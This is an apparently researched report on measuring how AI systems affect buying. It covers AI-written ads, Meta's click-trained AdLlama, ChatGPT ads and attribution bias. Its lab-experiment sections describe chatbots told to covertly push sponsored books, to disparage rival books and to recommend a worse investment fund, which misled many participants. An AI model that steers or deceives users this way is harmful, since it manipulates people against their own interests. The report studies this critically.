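Comparing only the 40% with the control group could mislead. If the software happened to send its AI-written messages to the keenest shoppers first, these customers would have bought more anyway. But the effect on them can still be recovered from the comparison of whole groups. Random assignment gives the control group the same mix of customers, so about 40% of it consists of people who would have got AI-written messages in the treatment group. The remaining 60% get human-written messages in either group and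 contribute nothing to the difference. With $y_T$ and $y_C$ for the average outcomes in the two groups, $e$ for the share who saw AI-written messages and $\tau_e$ for the average effect on them,

$$y_T-y_C = e\,\tau_e+(1-e)\times 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \tau_e=\frac{y_T-y_C}{e}.$$

Calculating the persuasion rate involves the same division. In this experiment, the share of customers who bought rose by 0.0048 percentage points, from a base of 0.16%. Dividing by 0.4 gives 0.012 points, or 12 extra buyers for every 100,000 people who saw an AI-written message. If these people would otherwise have bought at the average rate, that is an increase of 7.4% instead of 3.0%. Dividing by 0.4 also raises the estimated effect on sales from 1.6% to 4.0%.

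The division increases the estimates and their standard errors by the same factor, so the estimates are no more certain. The 95% interval for the increase in buyers is about 1% to 14%. The interval for sales is wider, from −12% to +20%, even with 13.7 million customers, because so few of them bought anything on the one day that Fang and colleagues analysed.

The calculation assumes that nobody in the control group saw an AI-written message, and that being in the treatment group changed nothing for the 60% who did not see one. It also depends on the share of the treatment group who did see one, which is given only as "approximately 40%". If the share was 35%, the increase in buyers would be 8.4%.

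Fang and colleagues also assume that the retailer chose the 40% at random. Even without this assumption, the division gives the effect on the people who saw the messages. The researchers need the assumption to use this result to estimate what would happen if everyone saw the messages, because the other 60% might respond differently.

Even the corrected figure does not separate the quality of the AI's writing from the number of different messages it produced. The software wrote nearly 2.7 million different messages for about 2.7 million people, enough for almost everyone to get their own, while about 3,400 customers in the control group shared each human-written message. The gain could come from better writing, from matching messages to customers, or from variety. A third group sharing a few thousand AI-written messages would have helped separate these explanations.

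### Who responded, and what they sent back

Customers who had spent little in the previous 30 days responded most. The table shows the effect on sales for customers below and above the median:

| Use of generative AI | Low recent spending | High recent spending |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | +27.8% | +6.8% |
| Interpreting search queries | +7.5% | −0.6% |
| Product descriptions | +5.6% | 0.0% |
| Push messages (intention-to-treat) | +20.6% | −5.9% |

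None of the effects on the high spenders is statistically significant. The gap between the groups is significant in every experiment except the chatbot's, where it is marginally significant. Customers who rarely logged in also responded more to the search and description changes. Sales to new customers rose by a larger percentage than sales to long-registered customers in all four experiments, but none of these differences is significant.

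The percentages also exaggerate the contrast between low and high spenders, because low spenders start from a lower base. The chatbot raised the chance of a purchase by 1.3 percentage points in both groups, and the product descriptions raised it by 0.05 to 0.06 points in both. Only the push messages clearly produced a larger absolute increase among infrequent buyers, and the absolute increase is what matters to a company deciding whom to target.

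Fang and colleagues found that neither return rates nor customer ratings got significantly worse in the four experiments for which they had data. If AI had led customers to buy things they did not want, returns would probably have risen or ratings fallen. Return rates fell by 3.9% with the product descriptions and by 11.4% with the push messages. The share of positive ratings rose by 4.5% with the chatbot, though this increase is only marginally significant.

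This is reassuring, but less so for the chatbot, which is the most likely of the four to persuade people. Only 3,076 people in its experiment bought anything, and the data are compatible with effects ranging from 9% fewer returns to 13% more. The fall in returns with the push messages looks implausibly large. Only 40% of the treatment group saw AI-written messages, so returns among those buyers would have had to fall by more than a quarter to produce it. Returns are also a crude measure of regret at this shop, because the average buyer in these four experiments spent between $12 and $27, and many people won't bother to send back something cheap.

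### Personalised video advertisements

Kapoor and Kumar (2025), in *Generative AI and Personalized Video Advertisements*, tested AI-generated video advertisements against a generic message. They worked with an Indian retailer of eco-friendly products that advertises to its customers on WhatsApp. The retailer filmed its brand ambassador for 10 to 15 minutes, and software turned the footage into a digital double that could greet each customer by name and suggest products based on past purchases. The AI produced the videos, but the marketing team wrote the messages.

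*Can Generative AI Create Low-Cost Personalized Video Ads That Engage Consumers?* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2025) is the researchers' summary of an experiment that randomly assigned 21,328 customers to a personalised video, a personalised image with text, or a generic video. The personalised video's click rate was 9.4 percentage points higher than the personalised image's and 6.5 points higher than the generic video's.

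The 6.5-point difference is the better measure of what personalisation added, because both groups watched a video. The two results imply that the generic video beat the personalised image by about 2.9 points. A company that tested only the two personalised versions could have credited AI with a gain that came partly from using video. Testing a generic image as well would have completed the factorial design and shown whether personalisation helps images as much as it helps videos.

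These results don't show whether the extra clicks led to purchases. Each customer also saw only one advertisement, and a video of a familiar person saying the customer's name may lose its effect once every shop sends them.

Kapoor and Kumar also estimate that AI cuts the cost of personalised videos by about 90%. They put the cost of 100,000 videos at $220,000 with AI and $12 million without it. But few retailers would film a celebrity greeting 100,000 customers, so the generic video is a more realistic alternative. After a one-time cost of $120,000, each personalised video costs about $1. At 6.5 extra clicks per 100 videos, each extra click costs about $15, excluding the one-time cost, which is a lot for a shop selling low-priced products such as washing-up liquid. A coupon might well be cheaper, because it costs the shop nothing unless somebody uses it. Kapoor and Kumar call their cost figures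 rough, and the experiment did not test a discount.

### Training a model on clicks

Fang and colleagues blame the failure of the Google titles on a model that was not tuned for advertising. Meta, which owns Facebook, has tested AdLlama, a model it tuned for that purpose. Meta's advertising software offers advertisers new versions of their text, and Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* how they trained AdLlama to write versions that attract more clicks.

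They started with old advertisements for which advertisers had tried several human-written texts with the same image and audience. From pairs of these texts, a scoring model learned to give the more successful text a higher score $r$, so that the estimated chance of text $A$ beating text $B$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}.$$

AdLlama then wrote new versions $y$ of an advertiser's text $x$, and the training adjusted it to maximise the average of

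$$r(x,y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}-\alpha\,\mathrm{length}(y).$$

The KL term measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, which limits how strange its writing can become as it is trained to score higher. The last term penalises long texts, which the model would otherwise tend to write. The method uses Facebook users' clicks to measure how good an advertisement is, so no one has to judge it.

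For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta gave AdLlama, a model that suggests rewritten ad text, to about half of 34,849 American advertisers, chosen at random. The others got a model trained only to imitate examples of well-rewritten ads. Compared with that model, AdLlama raised the click rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3% (95% confidence interval for the increase, roughly 1% to 13%). This is an intention-to-treat effect, meaning it covers all advertisers given AdLlama, whether or not they used its suggestions.

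Both groups had AI, so the 6.7% measures the value of training on clicks and doesn't measure whether either model writes better than a person. The experiment resembles the Netflix comparison between a new recommender and an old one. Part of the gain may come from the number of versions advertisers created rather than from better writing. Advertisers with AdLlama created 19.9 versions of their texts on average, compared with 16.8 in the other group, and Meta's software shows people the versions that do best. With more versions to choose from, the best one tends to be better even if the average quality is the same.

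Jiang and colleagues used clicks because purchases are too rare to measure precisely, though they acknowledge that purchases are the real goal. A model that learns to attract clicks may attract people who are merely curious, in which case sales would rise by less than 6.7%. Meta also decides who sees each advertisement, which can distort comparisons between them.

### Advertisements inside AI assistants

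According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), company documentation in May 2026 described paid advertisements in ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and the AI summaries in Google's search results, but none in the Gemini app, Grok or DeepSeek. OpenAI's *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT Ads* explains that ChatGPT chooses advertisements based on the current conversation and, depending on the country and the user's settings, information from the user's wider use of ChatGPT. It labels the advertisements and keeps them separate from its answers.

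Nobody appears to have published a randomised experiment that measures how these advertisements affect purchases. The available results mostly come from attribution, which credits an advertisement with the sales that follow it. For example, *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that WeightWatchers' attributed cost per new customer was 15.3% lower on ChatGPT than its average for search advertising.

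Someone who asks ChatGPT about weight-loss programmes may be about to join one anyway, so the attributed cost per customer can be far below the cost of gaining a customer who wouldn't have joined without the advertisement. Search advertising has the same problem, though perhaps to a different degree. If half of the customers credited to search joined because of the advertisement, ChatGPT would be the cheaper source of extra customers only if more than 42% of the customers credited to it did too. The attributed costs can't show whether that is the case.

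The owner of BestMoney and other comparison websites gets more than 1% of its finance conversions through ads in ChatGPT, according to *ChatGPT ads drive over 1% of BestMoney owner's finance conversions* (Constantin, 2026). Its marketing chief told Constantin that the right measure is "lift, not last click". OpenAI is working with measurement companies on experiments in which an advertiser would run its campaign in some regions but not others, then compare sales without tracking individual customers. One of these companies has reported a statistically significant lift for the wellness brand Dose, with 67% of the extra purchases coming from new customers.

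Regional experiments would be a clear improvement if the advertiser used enough areas and chose them at random. But comparing areas with and without ChatGPT advertisements would only measure the overall effect of those advertisements. To measure what the AI adds, OpenAI would have to show some users an advertisement chosen based on their conversation and others a standard one in the same place. A third group would need to receive a discount for comparison.

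Advertisers may soon rely more on conversations with AI to persuade people. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", which let people who click on an advertisement talk to a business's AI agent. Such an agent would be much more like the chatbot that Salvi and colleagues instructed to promote sponsored books than like a labelled advertisement below an answer.

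## Controlled experiments in which chatbots steer purchases

Researchers have tested AI agents instructed to sell particular products, using paid participants instead of real shoppers. An early paper, *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), showed that an assistant built on GPT-4 could steer people towards one product without their noticing. Later experiments used newer models and better comparisons, but none included a discount.

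### A pitch compared with a prominent position

Salvi and colleagues ran their e-book experiment in January and February 2026 with 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each participant chose one free book from 5,495 Kindle titles, which cost $7.40 on average. Some used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to a chatbot randomly assigned to run on Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek v3.2, Qwen3 235B or Gemini 3 Pro.

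| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Kept the book when offered $1 instead | Change in that share after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 33.1% | −1.2 pp (not significant) |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 30.3% | −3.2 pp |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 37.6% | −5.2 pp |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 38.7% | −5.0 pp |
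| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 38.2% | −5.2 pp |

Without any promotion, about 20% of each group would have chosen a sponsored book. The instruction to persuade added 34.4 percentage points to the share who chose one. By DellaVigna and Gentzkow's persuasion-rate formula, it persuaded 47% of the people who would have picked an unsponsored book without that instruction.

Putting sponsored books first on the search page had little effect, and possibly none. The 95% interval for the share of participants who chose one is 18% to 27%. Position probably matters more in real shops, since advertisers pay to be at the top. Participants had nothing to do but choose a book, so they may have looked further down the list than a hurried shopper would. The persuading chatbot therefore outperformed a conventional sales tactic that was weak in this experiment.

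In an ordinary sponsored listing, an advertiser writes only its own text, but the persuading chatbot described every book, including the rivals. It used superlatives or emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for the others, and it linked sponsored books to the reader's stated tastes 65 points more often. It added caveats or warnings to unsponsored books 55 points more often. Conversations with more hedging about the rivals were more likely to end with a sponsored choice, and hedging was more strongly linked to that choice than any kind of praise. The researchers did not randomise these tactics, so something about the reader or the request may explain both the hedging and the choice.

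A shop could do much of this without AI that adapts to the reader. It could write a lively description of each sponsored book and a dull one of each rival, then show the same text to everyone. The experiment had no group that saw fixed descriptions like these, so it can't show how much of the 34.4 points would remain in a comparison with them.

The results don't show which model persuades best. In the main persuasion group, 47.6% of participants who used GPT-5.2 chose a sponsored book, compared with 67.9% of those who used Claude Opus 4.5. But only about 80 people used each model in each group, and no difference between models was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

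### Whether people valued what they chose

The groups did not differ significantly in how many people kept their book instead of swapping it for a dollar. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot had genuinely convinced people, since those it had merely pressured would readily have taken the money. But many readers may not have cared much which book they got, because the chatbot picked its five suggestions to fit their request from a catalogue of well-liked books. In that case, they would have valued the book the chatbot steered them to about as much as the one they would otherwise have chosen.

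The data can't rule out a moderate effect on value either. The share of people who kept their book was 7.4 percentage points higher in the main persuasion group than in the chatbot placement group (interval −2 to +17 points, corrected for multiple comparisons). Across all three persuasion groups, 38.2% kept it, compared with 31.7% in the two placement groups. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, but the pooled comparison was unplanned, and two of the three persuasion groups took part a few weeks later than the other groups.

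The books were free and no group got a discount, so the experiment didn't directly measure what price cut would have matched the chatbot's pitch. Participants' choices between their book and a dollar do give a rough upper limit. In the main persuasion group, 62% preferred a dollar to the book they had picked. Anyone who prefers a dollar to book A should also prefer book B plus a dollar to book A, unless book B has negative value to them. For these people, adding a dollar to any rival book would have outweighed the pitch.

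If the people who picked sponsored books were like the rest of their group, the pitch had a price equivalent of less than $1 for about three in five of them. In a pilot that offered $2, almost everyone took the money. People may also have preferred cash because the book would arrive later, and real choices are not always this consistent. Even so, a pitch worth very little in money could have had a 34-point effect on which book people picked.

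The researchers then revealed which books had been sponsored and offered the swap again. In the main persuasion group, 26 of the roughly 152 people who had kept their book (about one in six) gave it up. In the search-page group, 10 of about 133 did. Five people in each group switched the other way. Salvi and colleagues describe the changes as modest, which is fair relative to all participants, but the loss among people who had wanted the book is large enough to worry a company that depends on repeat customers.

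### Advice to choose a worse fund

When a chatbot steers a reader from one novel to a sponsored one, it may have manipulated her or found her a better book. Because tastes differ, nobody can say whether she was worse off. Researchers could tell only if one option were worse for everyone.

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had investors choose between two funds that tracked the same index. In each of six periods, an investor received 100 units of experimental money, worth 25p in total. Before seeing the funds, she decided how many units, $x$, to put into an index fund every period. Fund A took a commission of 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value. Fund B took 6 units and 3%.

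If $G$ is the growth that the market gives to each unit paid in every period, the two funds return

$$R_A=0.91\,(x-2)\,G \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_B=0.97\,(x-6)\,G.$$

Growth is the same for both funds, so it doesn't affect which is better. Fund B returns more if $0.97x-5.82 > 0.91x-1.82$, which happens when $x$ is above 66.7. Someone who invests 45 units gets $39.1G$ from fund A and $37.8G$ from fund B. Someone who invests all 100 gets $89.2G$ from A and $91.2G$ from B. For any given $x$, one fund pays less whatever the market does, so it is the worse choice for both cautious and adventurous investors.

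Greubel and colleagues randomly chose which fund each adviser promoted, to separate steering from helping. Promoting the worse fund can cause a mistake that promoting the better one can prevent. The chatbot ran on GPT-5 mini and had information on the fees and the investor's payment, but no guidance on how to persuade. In a separate check, the same model identified the better fund 99% of the time, so when it recommended the worse one, it was following instructions.

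| Who gave advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with neutral presentation | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Another participant | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| A self-reported financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7% chose the better fund. The neutral chatbot raised that share by 23.6 points when it promoted the better fund and cut it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. The drop was larger because more people would have chosen the better fund anyway, so more could be swayed away from it than towards it. The chatbot was more persuasive when it promoted the better fund: it persuaded 65% of those who would otherwise have chosen the worse one, while its promotion of the worse fund misled 46% of those who would otherwise have chosen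 well.

The two effects almost cancel out. If the chatbot promoted each fund half of the time, about 61% of investors would choose the better one, slightly fewer than without advice. An experiment that measured only the average quality of decisions would find little effect, even though the chatbot was changing many of them.

The chatbot could mislead even the group that did well without advice. Among investors who put in at least 67 units, 87.7% chose correctly on their own, but only 48.4% did when the neutral chatbot promoted the worse fund. Many who chose correctly on their own had probably followed a simple rule, such as choosing the lower percentage fee, which happened to be right for large investments. That rule gave the wrong answer for smaller investments, where 28.1% chose correctly without advice and 74.4% did when a neutral chatbot promoted the better fund.

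The comparisons with no advice are weaker because the researchers ran the groups on different days, and some participant characteristics differed between groups. Adjusting for these characteristics changes the two effects only slightly, to 21.6 and 30.2 points. The 52.8-point gap between the chatbot promoting one fund and promoting the other does not have this problem, because the researchers randomised which fund an adviser promoted.

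The fees are a price, so the chatbot persuaded people to pay more for the same investment. But every investor faced the same two sets of fees and had to work out the difference themselves, so the experiment can't show how large or obvious the difference would have to be to outweigh the chatbot's advice.

### Labels, disclosed interests and detection

Salvi and colleagues also tested disclosure. Participants in the labelled group read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and each sponsored book carried a label. The share who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower than in the unlabelled group. This difference is not statistically significant, and the interval runs from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 4, so labels may have had no effect or reduced that share by a fair amount. The unlabelled group took part in January and the labelled group in a second study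 in February, so the comparison lacks the full protection of random assignment.

Greubel and colleagues tested another kind of disclosure. Investors who used the bank's chatbot were notified that another participant, playing the bank, would earn a bonus that depended on their choice. Their choices hardly differed from those of investors who used the neutral chatbot. The experiment can't rule out that the notice protected up to about 9% of investors when the chatbot promoted the worse fund. The notice left out which fund paid the bonus. A more specific one might work better, but the labels on the e-books were specific, and more than half of the readers who saw them still picked a sponsored book.

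After the shopping task, Salvi and colleagues asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, towards which books. Each participant's detection score was the share of the books they named that were actually sponsored, and participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

| Group | Noticed bias | Correct among those who noticed | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
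| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with labels | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

Most people did not notice the persuasion, but those who did usually knew which books the chatbot was pushing. About 11% reported bias even in the placement groups, where their guesses about which books were promoted were not much better than chance, so some people will report bias whatever the chatbot does. With the chatbot that hid its intent, the share of people who chose a sponsored book was 13.8 points higher than with the chatbot that only put sponsored books first. The share who reported bias was only 4 points higher, which is not a significant difference.

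Hiding the intent reduced the share of participants who chose a sponsored book from 61.2% to 40.7%. The chatbot had to keep its descriptions similar in length and tone down its pitch, so it could no longer use some of its most effective tactics.

In the labelled group, around 60% said they had noticed no bias, although the warning and labels had told them about the promotion. They may have overlooked the labels, or seen them and not considered open promotion a form of bias, so the low detection score is weak evidence that they missed the labels.

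Customer ratings would not have revealed the problem either. Investors gave the neutral chatbot an average satisfaction rating of 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. Stable ratings at a real retailer, like those Fang and colleagues found after the introduction of AI, therefore don't rule out a good deal of bad advice.

### Human persuaders as the baseline

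A shop can also hire people to persuade customers in conversation. In the fund experiment, human advisers each earned £2.50 if the investor chose the fund they promoted, which gave them a strong incentive to persuade. Ordinary participants acting as advisers raised the share of good choices by 16.4 points or cut it by 14.9, depending on which fund they promoted. Both effects are clearly smaller than the chatbot's.

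Professionals came closer to the chatbots, beating the ordinary participants both at promoting the better fund and at giving harmful advice. Their harmful advice worked nearly as well as the chatbots', with no significant difference. The chatbots' 6.4-point lead over professionals in promoting the better fund is only marginally significant. Just 200 investors talked to a professional, so the experiment leaves open whether AI persuades better than a trained adviser. It shows that a small, cheap model came at least close to matching one in a short text chat. Professionals might do better with clients who know them.

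The chatbot and the human advisers used broadly similar arguments and exchanged about as many messages with investors. Greubel and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini to rate how persuasive each conversation was, without telling it who had given the advice. The chatbot's conversations averaged 6.2 out of 9 and the humans' averaged 4.7. Accounting for this score reduced the difference in success from 12.2 points to 2.2. GPT-5 mini had also given the chatbot's advice, so it could have preferred its own style, although Claude Haiku 4.5 gave similar results.

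The experiment had no simpler baseline in which a line on the screen recommended one fund. Both the chatbot and the human advisers usually made a clear recommendation, and investors most often sent just one message. People who can't tell which fund is better might follow any recommendation. If so, much of the chatbot's effect could be achieved without a conversation.

How AI-written advertisements compare with human-written ones depends on the task. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) asked 400 people to choose between one-line advertisements for a fictional phone. GPT-3.5 and humans had each written one for people high in openness to experience and one for people high in neuroticism. Participants chose GPT-3.5's advertisements 51.1% of the time, so they showed no clear preference for either source.

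People high in openness rated their purchase intention at 4.14 out of 5 after seeing the machine's advertisement matched to that trait, compared with 3.69 for everyone else. Personalisation may not explain this gap, because it compares different people looking at the same advertisement. Open-minded people may like new phones more whatever the text says, and researchers can't randomise personality. For neuroticism, the matched readers gave lower ratings, but not significantly.

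In the second study, 800 people chose between advertisements with text and images, made for a general audience. Newer models wrote the AI versions, each based on one of four principles of persuasion, and an image generator illustrated them. Participants preferred the AI version 59.1% of the time. The preference was clear when the ads appealed to authority (63.0%) or popularity (62.5%), but choices were about evenly split when they appealed to scarcity (51.5%).

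The two studies don't show that AI is better at general persuasion than at personalisation, because they used different models, formats and human competitors. The second study also tested only one pair of advertisements for each of four principles. With 800 participants, it measured preferences within those four pairs quite precisely, but four pairs can't show much about AI and human advertisements in general. A researcher had also picked the best AI version from the output of three models.

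The second study still matters for the choice of baseline. An AI-written advertisement shown to everyone is a generic promotion that requires no predictions about individuals. If AI can improve the generic message this much, a company should compare its personalised messages with the best generic one that AI can write.

Participants who correctly identified the AI advertisement chose it 50.3% of the time, compared with 71.5% of the time for those who thought a human had made it. Meguellati and colleagues conclude that quality outweighs the bias against AI, because 50.3% is higher than the 40.9% that human advertisements got overall. But the participants who identified the AI advertisement were almost evenly split, with 49.7% choosing the human version. Participants were also asked about AI only after they had chosen, so some may have guessed that AI made the advertisement they liked less.

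None of these participants bought anything. They stated preferences and intentions, which cost nothing, and no price varied.

### Spending their own money

The smallest experiment is also the closest to an ordinary purchase. In *The price of advice*, Zac and Gal studied 265 laboratory participants, who each had €15 to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and could keep whatever they did not spend. One group used ordinary search, and the others had help from ChatGPT, Gemini or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive products within the budget.

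People with AI help spent more than the search group, and those with the steering version spent over €1 more on average, or at least 7% of the budget. The products were no better, judging by Amazon's customer ratings. The participants did not notice the steering. They trusted the AI less than the search group trusted search, and found the task harder.

Zac and Gal attribute part of the extra spending to what the AI showed people. The chatbots favoured established brands, which often cost more, so part of the effect may come from the choice of products and have little to do with how the chatbots argued for them. Because Amazon's search favours bestsellers, the control group already had something like a popularity list, which is a stronger baseline than no recommendations.

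The figure of more than €1 includes whatever ordinary ChatGPT would have added. Isolating the effect of the instruction to steer requires comparing the two versions of ChatGPT. But if spending had a standard deviation of €3, the standard error of the difference between two groups of about 66 people would be about €0.50, and a true effect of that size would usually go undetected. Ratings are also a crude measure of quality, because most T-shirts on Amazon get similar scores and a durable one may not stand out.

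### Paid attention, small stakes and instructions to promote

Researchers paid all of these participants, and the task required most of them to read what the AI had written. In a shop, many visitors would ignore the chatbot. If 5% of visitors talked to it and it swayed 34.4% of them, the intention-to-treat effect across all visitors would be 1.7 percentage points. This calculation is only a guide, because people who choose to use a shopping assistant may respond more or less than people who are required to use one.

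The e-book readers also had to pick a book to finish the task, and the investors had to pick a fund. The experiments therefore measure how far a chatbot shifts choices between products, but provide little evidence about whether it would increase a retailer's total sales.

The stakes were tiny. Most readers valued their book at less than a dollar. In the fund experiment, the expected cost of choosing the worse fund, calculated from the fees and the chances of market gains, was about 6p for someone who invested everything and never exceeded 9p. The average participant earned £4.46. Few people would check advice carefully to save 6p. With a pension at stake, they might compare the fees properly or ask someone else, which would reduce the chatbot's effect. But people also seek advice when decisions are harder and more important, so the effect could remain large. These experiments don't show which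 tendency is stronger.

The models' instructions matter most when interpreting the results. Salvi and colleagues told the models to "strongly nudge" people towards sponsored books and not to be afraid to be explicit. The prompt added that participants had consented to deception, which may have made the models more willing to mislead them. The 61.2% therefore measures what frontier models could do on request in January 2026, not how often a commercial assistant behaves this way.

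A company's chatbot could be less or more persuasive than those tested. A retailer that wants repeat customers might forbid its chatbot to disparage rival products, which seems to be the most effective tactic. But a company could also promote the products that suit each customer best and keep whatever wording sold most. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, gave the models no purchase histories and did not train them on sales. In Zac and Gal's experiment, people who used the ordinary versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, which had no instructions to promote anything, still spent more than people who searched.

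## Estimates made without random assignment

Most advertisers judge an AI system from ordinary records of what customers saw, clicked and bought, not from experiments. The industry's standard rule is last-click attribution, which credits each sale to the last link the customer followed before buying. A good recommender shows people what they are already likely to choose, so the better it predicts, the more credit it gets for sales that would have happened anyway.

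### Clicks that would have happened anyway

*Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (Sharma, Hofman and Watts, 2015) gives the example of a customer who clicks on a recommended hat while looking at winter gloves on Amazon. The visit to the hat's page is logged as coming from the recommendation, but someone shopping for winter clothes might have searched for a hat anyway.

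One study used nine months of browsing by 2.1 million people to estimate how product recommendations affect clicks. The researchers could not switch the recommendations off, so they looked for products whose traffic suddenly rose at least fivefold while direct visits to the products recommended on their pages stayed fairly steady. If interest in a recommended product hasn't changed, any extra clicks on it come from more people seeing the recommendation.

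Suppose a web page selling gloves recommends a hat. The page normally gets 100 visits a day, and 12 of those visitors click on the hat. One day the page gets 1,100 visits and the hat gets 42 clicks. The 1,000 extra visits produced 30 extra clicks, so the recommendation causes a click on 3% of visits. On a normal day it causes only 3 of the 12 clicks, and the other 9 visitors would have found the hat anyway.

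Sharma and colleagues found that recommendations caused a click on about 3% of visits, and that at least 75% of clicks on recommendations would have happened without them. Recommendations seemed to produce about 30% of product page views, but by this estimate they caused only about 8%. That is close to the result of a randomised test at a Latin American shop, where recommendations raised page views by 5–9%.

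The products with sudden traffic were more popular than average and included many e-books, so the 75% may not hold for the rest of Amazon. The recommendations were also the same for every visitor to a product page. Personalised recommendations could cause a larger share of their clicks if they showed people products they didn't know about, or a smaller share if they mostly showed people what they had come to buy.

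### Advertising estimates checked against experiments

The best way to measure this bias is to take a randomised experiment, ignore its control group, and check whether the remaining data give the same result. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) did this with 15 Facebook campaigns from 2015.

In one of them, a retailer advertised for two weeks to a test group drawn at random from 25.5 million users. Only 37% of the test group saw the advertisements. Among those who saw them, 0.079% bought something, compared with 0.025% of those who didn't. (The researchers multiplied all purchase rates by an undisclosed constant, which doesn't change the ratios between them.) The advertisements therefore seem to have more than tripled purchases.

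The control group shows that this is wrong. Dividing the difference between the whole test group and the whole control group by the 37%, as with the AI-written push messages, gives an effect of 0.033 percentage points on the people who saw the advertisements. Without them, 0.046% of these people would still have bought something. With $W=1$ for people who saw the advertisements and $W=0$ for people who did not, the simple comparison splits into two parts:

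$$\underbrace{E[Y\mid W=1]-E[Y\mid W=0]}_{0.054}=\underbrace{E[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid W=1]}_{\text{effect: }0.033}+\underbrace{E[Y(0)\mid W=1]-E[Y(0)\mid W=0]}_{\text{selection: }0.021}$$

The selection term is the difference in purchases that would have existed without any advertising. It exaggerates the percentage increase by making the gain too large and the starting point too low. The true increase is 0.033/0.046, or about 73% using unrounded figures, while the simple comparison gives 0.054/0.025, or 216%.

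Gordon and colleagues describe three sources of selection. People have to be on Facebook to see an advertisement, and people who are online more also buy more online. Facebook's software identifies which users tend to buy and shows them the advertisement more often. Each advertisement also has to win an auction, so who sees it depends on which users other advertisers are bidding for. Selection can also make an advertisement look less effective than it is. For example, if the software targets people who click a lot, it may reach people who rarely buy.

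Analysts usually try to remove selection by comparing people who saw the advertisement with similar people who did not. A common method estimates each person's chance of seeing it from characteristics such as age, location and activity on Facebook, then compares people with the same estimated chance. This works only if no unrecorded characteristic affects both who sees the advertisement and who buys. The table shows how five such methods did on three of the campaigns, using the richest data available:

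| Campaign | Simple comparison | Adjusted estimates | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +216% | +37% to +100% | +73% |
| 9 | about +3,950% | +1,306% to +1,724% | +2.4% |
| 15 | +25% | −14% to −12% | +2.4% |

The simple comparisons here come from the purchase rates in each group. Gordon and colleagues list them as 316%, 4,074% and 126%, but those figures appear to be one group's purchase rate as a percentage of the other's, so each would be 100 percentage points higher than the increase.

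Adjustment worked tolerably well for campaign 4 but failed badly for campaign 9, where only 6.6% of the test group saw the advertisement and the software could be very selective about who saw it. In half of the 14 campaigns that measured purchases, the adjusted estimates were off by more than a factor of three. An advertiser could not have detected these errors with the usual checks, because the matched groups looked alike on the recorded characteristics. To correct the estimate for campaign 9, the researchers would have needed additional information with five to ten times the explanatory power of everything they had.

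More data and better software have not solved the problem. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, repeated the exercise with 663 Facebook experiments and more than 5,000 facts about each user. They tried matching again, along with double machine learning, which works like the best-scoring method at DoorDash. The table shows the median increase by each method:

| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
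|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as page views | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as purchases | 5% | 24% | 64% |

For purchases, the better method's median estimate was almost five times too high. Dividing every estimate by five wouldn't fix this, because the error varies a lot between campaigns. The researchers blame the data more than the methods. Facebook runs an auction for each chance to show someone an advertisement but does not keep most of the details that decided who won, and advertisers have even less data than Facebook.

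Even the experimental figures in these studies compare an AI-targeted advertisement with none from that company, so they don't show what the targeting added.

### Search advertisements at eBay

The problem is particularly severe in search advertising, because advertisers pay for each click, and the people who click are often looking for that advertiser. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2013) tested this at eBay, which used algorithms to manage more than 100 million keywords.

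In March 2012, eBay stopped paying for advertisements on searches that contained its own name, such as "ebay shoes", on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine. It kept paying on Google, which served as the comparison. Free search results replaced 99.5% of the lost clicks, because people who wanted eBay clicked on the unpaid link below. The remaining 0.5% loss has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the true loss could be as high as 4%. A before-and-after comparison without Google would have shown a 5.6% fall in clicks, most of it seasonal. eBay chose the search engines deliberately, so the test was not randomised, but further tests on Google gave similar results.

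eBay ran a randomised test on searches that didn't mention its name. For 60 days, it stopped advertising on these searches in randomly chosen areas that made up 30% of its American traffic. Sales did not fall by a statistically significant amount. The advertisements brought in new users and raised purchases among people who had bought only one or two things in the previous year. But most of the advertising money went on frequent customers, whose purchases did not change, so Blake and colleagues calculate that the average return was negative.

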